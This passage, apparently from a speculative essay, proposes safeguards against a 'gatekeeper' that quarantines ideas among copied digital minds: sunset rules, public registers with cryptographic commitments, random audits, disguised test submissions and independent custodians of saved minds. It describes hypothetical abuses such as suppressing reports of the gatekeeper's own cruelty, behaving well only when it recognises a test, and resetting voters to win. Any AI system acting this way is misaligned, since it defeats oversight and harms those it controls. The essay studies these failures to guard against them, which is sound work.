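An operator can test how much a restriction harms copies' work, which nobody could do for the Index's readers. It could let a separate group of carers, started from the same saved states, live without any quarantine for several years and compare their work with everyone else's. Blasutto and de la Croix had to build a model because they had no Italy without an Index to use as a comparison. The test would be most useful if the gatekeeper did not control the free group, since a gatekeeper in control might shut the group down as soon as the results looked unfavourable.

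### Which safeguards might hold

A time limit works best if the restriction ends unless someone acts to extend it. Suppose ten independent panels share the decision, and each is 90 percent likely to favour release. Release happens only 35 percent of the time if all ten must approve it, but almost always if all ten must approve an extension. A gatekeeper could get around the limit by treating a reworded doctrine as a new idea, so the limit should cover the subject as well as the text. Automatic release will occasionally let something harmful out, so instructions for weapons need separate rules that are openly permanent.

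A public register could list every hold, with its start and end dates and the kind of harm the gatekeeper fears. To avoid giving hints, it could leave out the subject until the hold ends. The gatekeeper could also publish a cryptographic commitment, a short code that software computes from the text and a random key. Nobody can feasibly work out the text from the code, but once the gatekeeper releases the text and key, anyone can check that they produce the same code. A gatekeeper that suppressed a report of its own cruelty could not then pass it off as a recipe for poison. The register would not reveal holds that the gatekeeper never entered, so carers also need to be free to report missing colleagues and delayed messages.

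Auditors can look for abuses by reading a random sample of the quarantined texts. If the gatekeeper quarantines 200 texts in a year and 10 of those decisions are abuses, an auditor who reads 20 of the texts has a 66 percent chance of finding at least one abuse. A short-lived reader could read the sample and choose only from fixed answers to questions such as whether a text contains an accusation against the gatekeeper. But someone outside would still have to check whether the accusation is true.

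Auditors can also test the gatekeeper without handling dangerous ideas. They could submit 40 harmless texts through ordinary channels, half of which would embarrass the gatekeeper. If the gatekeeper held 8 of the embarrassing texts and only 1 of the others, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The texts would have to look like real submissions, because a gatekeeper that recognised the test would behave well during it.

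Before resetting a carer who objects, the gatekeeper should have to give the carer's saved state to an independent custodian. An appeal panel could then restart the carer and hear its side. This makes a wrongful reset partly reversible, though the carer still has not consented and does not get back the lost time. A stored carer cannot complain if it is forgotten, so the hearing should take place automatically by a fixed date. Several custodians would be safer than one. If each had a 10 percent chance of giving in to pressure to delete the file, and they decided independently, all three of three custodians would give in only once in a thousand cases. Three copies of the same mind would not give that protection, because their decisions would not be independent.

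The gatekeeper's stake in the result is harder to remove. Its budget should not depend on how many ideas it holds, and it should not employ the carers or judge complaints about itself. Short terms would help, with successors chosen by lot from different kinds of mind. Even so, people who do this work for years may all come to see every new idea as a threat. The panel should therefore include some people harmed by a wrongful ban as well as some harmed by a dangerous idea.

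A gatekeeper with complete control of the computers could ignore all these rules, so someone else must hold part of the power to enforce them. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that a good institution might resist every change except those from a few approved sources, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. The carers could vote on whether to continue the quarantine system, after hearing from people who have lived without it. But the gatekeeper could win that vote by resetting the voters to a time when they still trusted it, unless some voters run on machines it cannot access.
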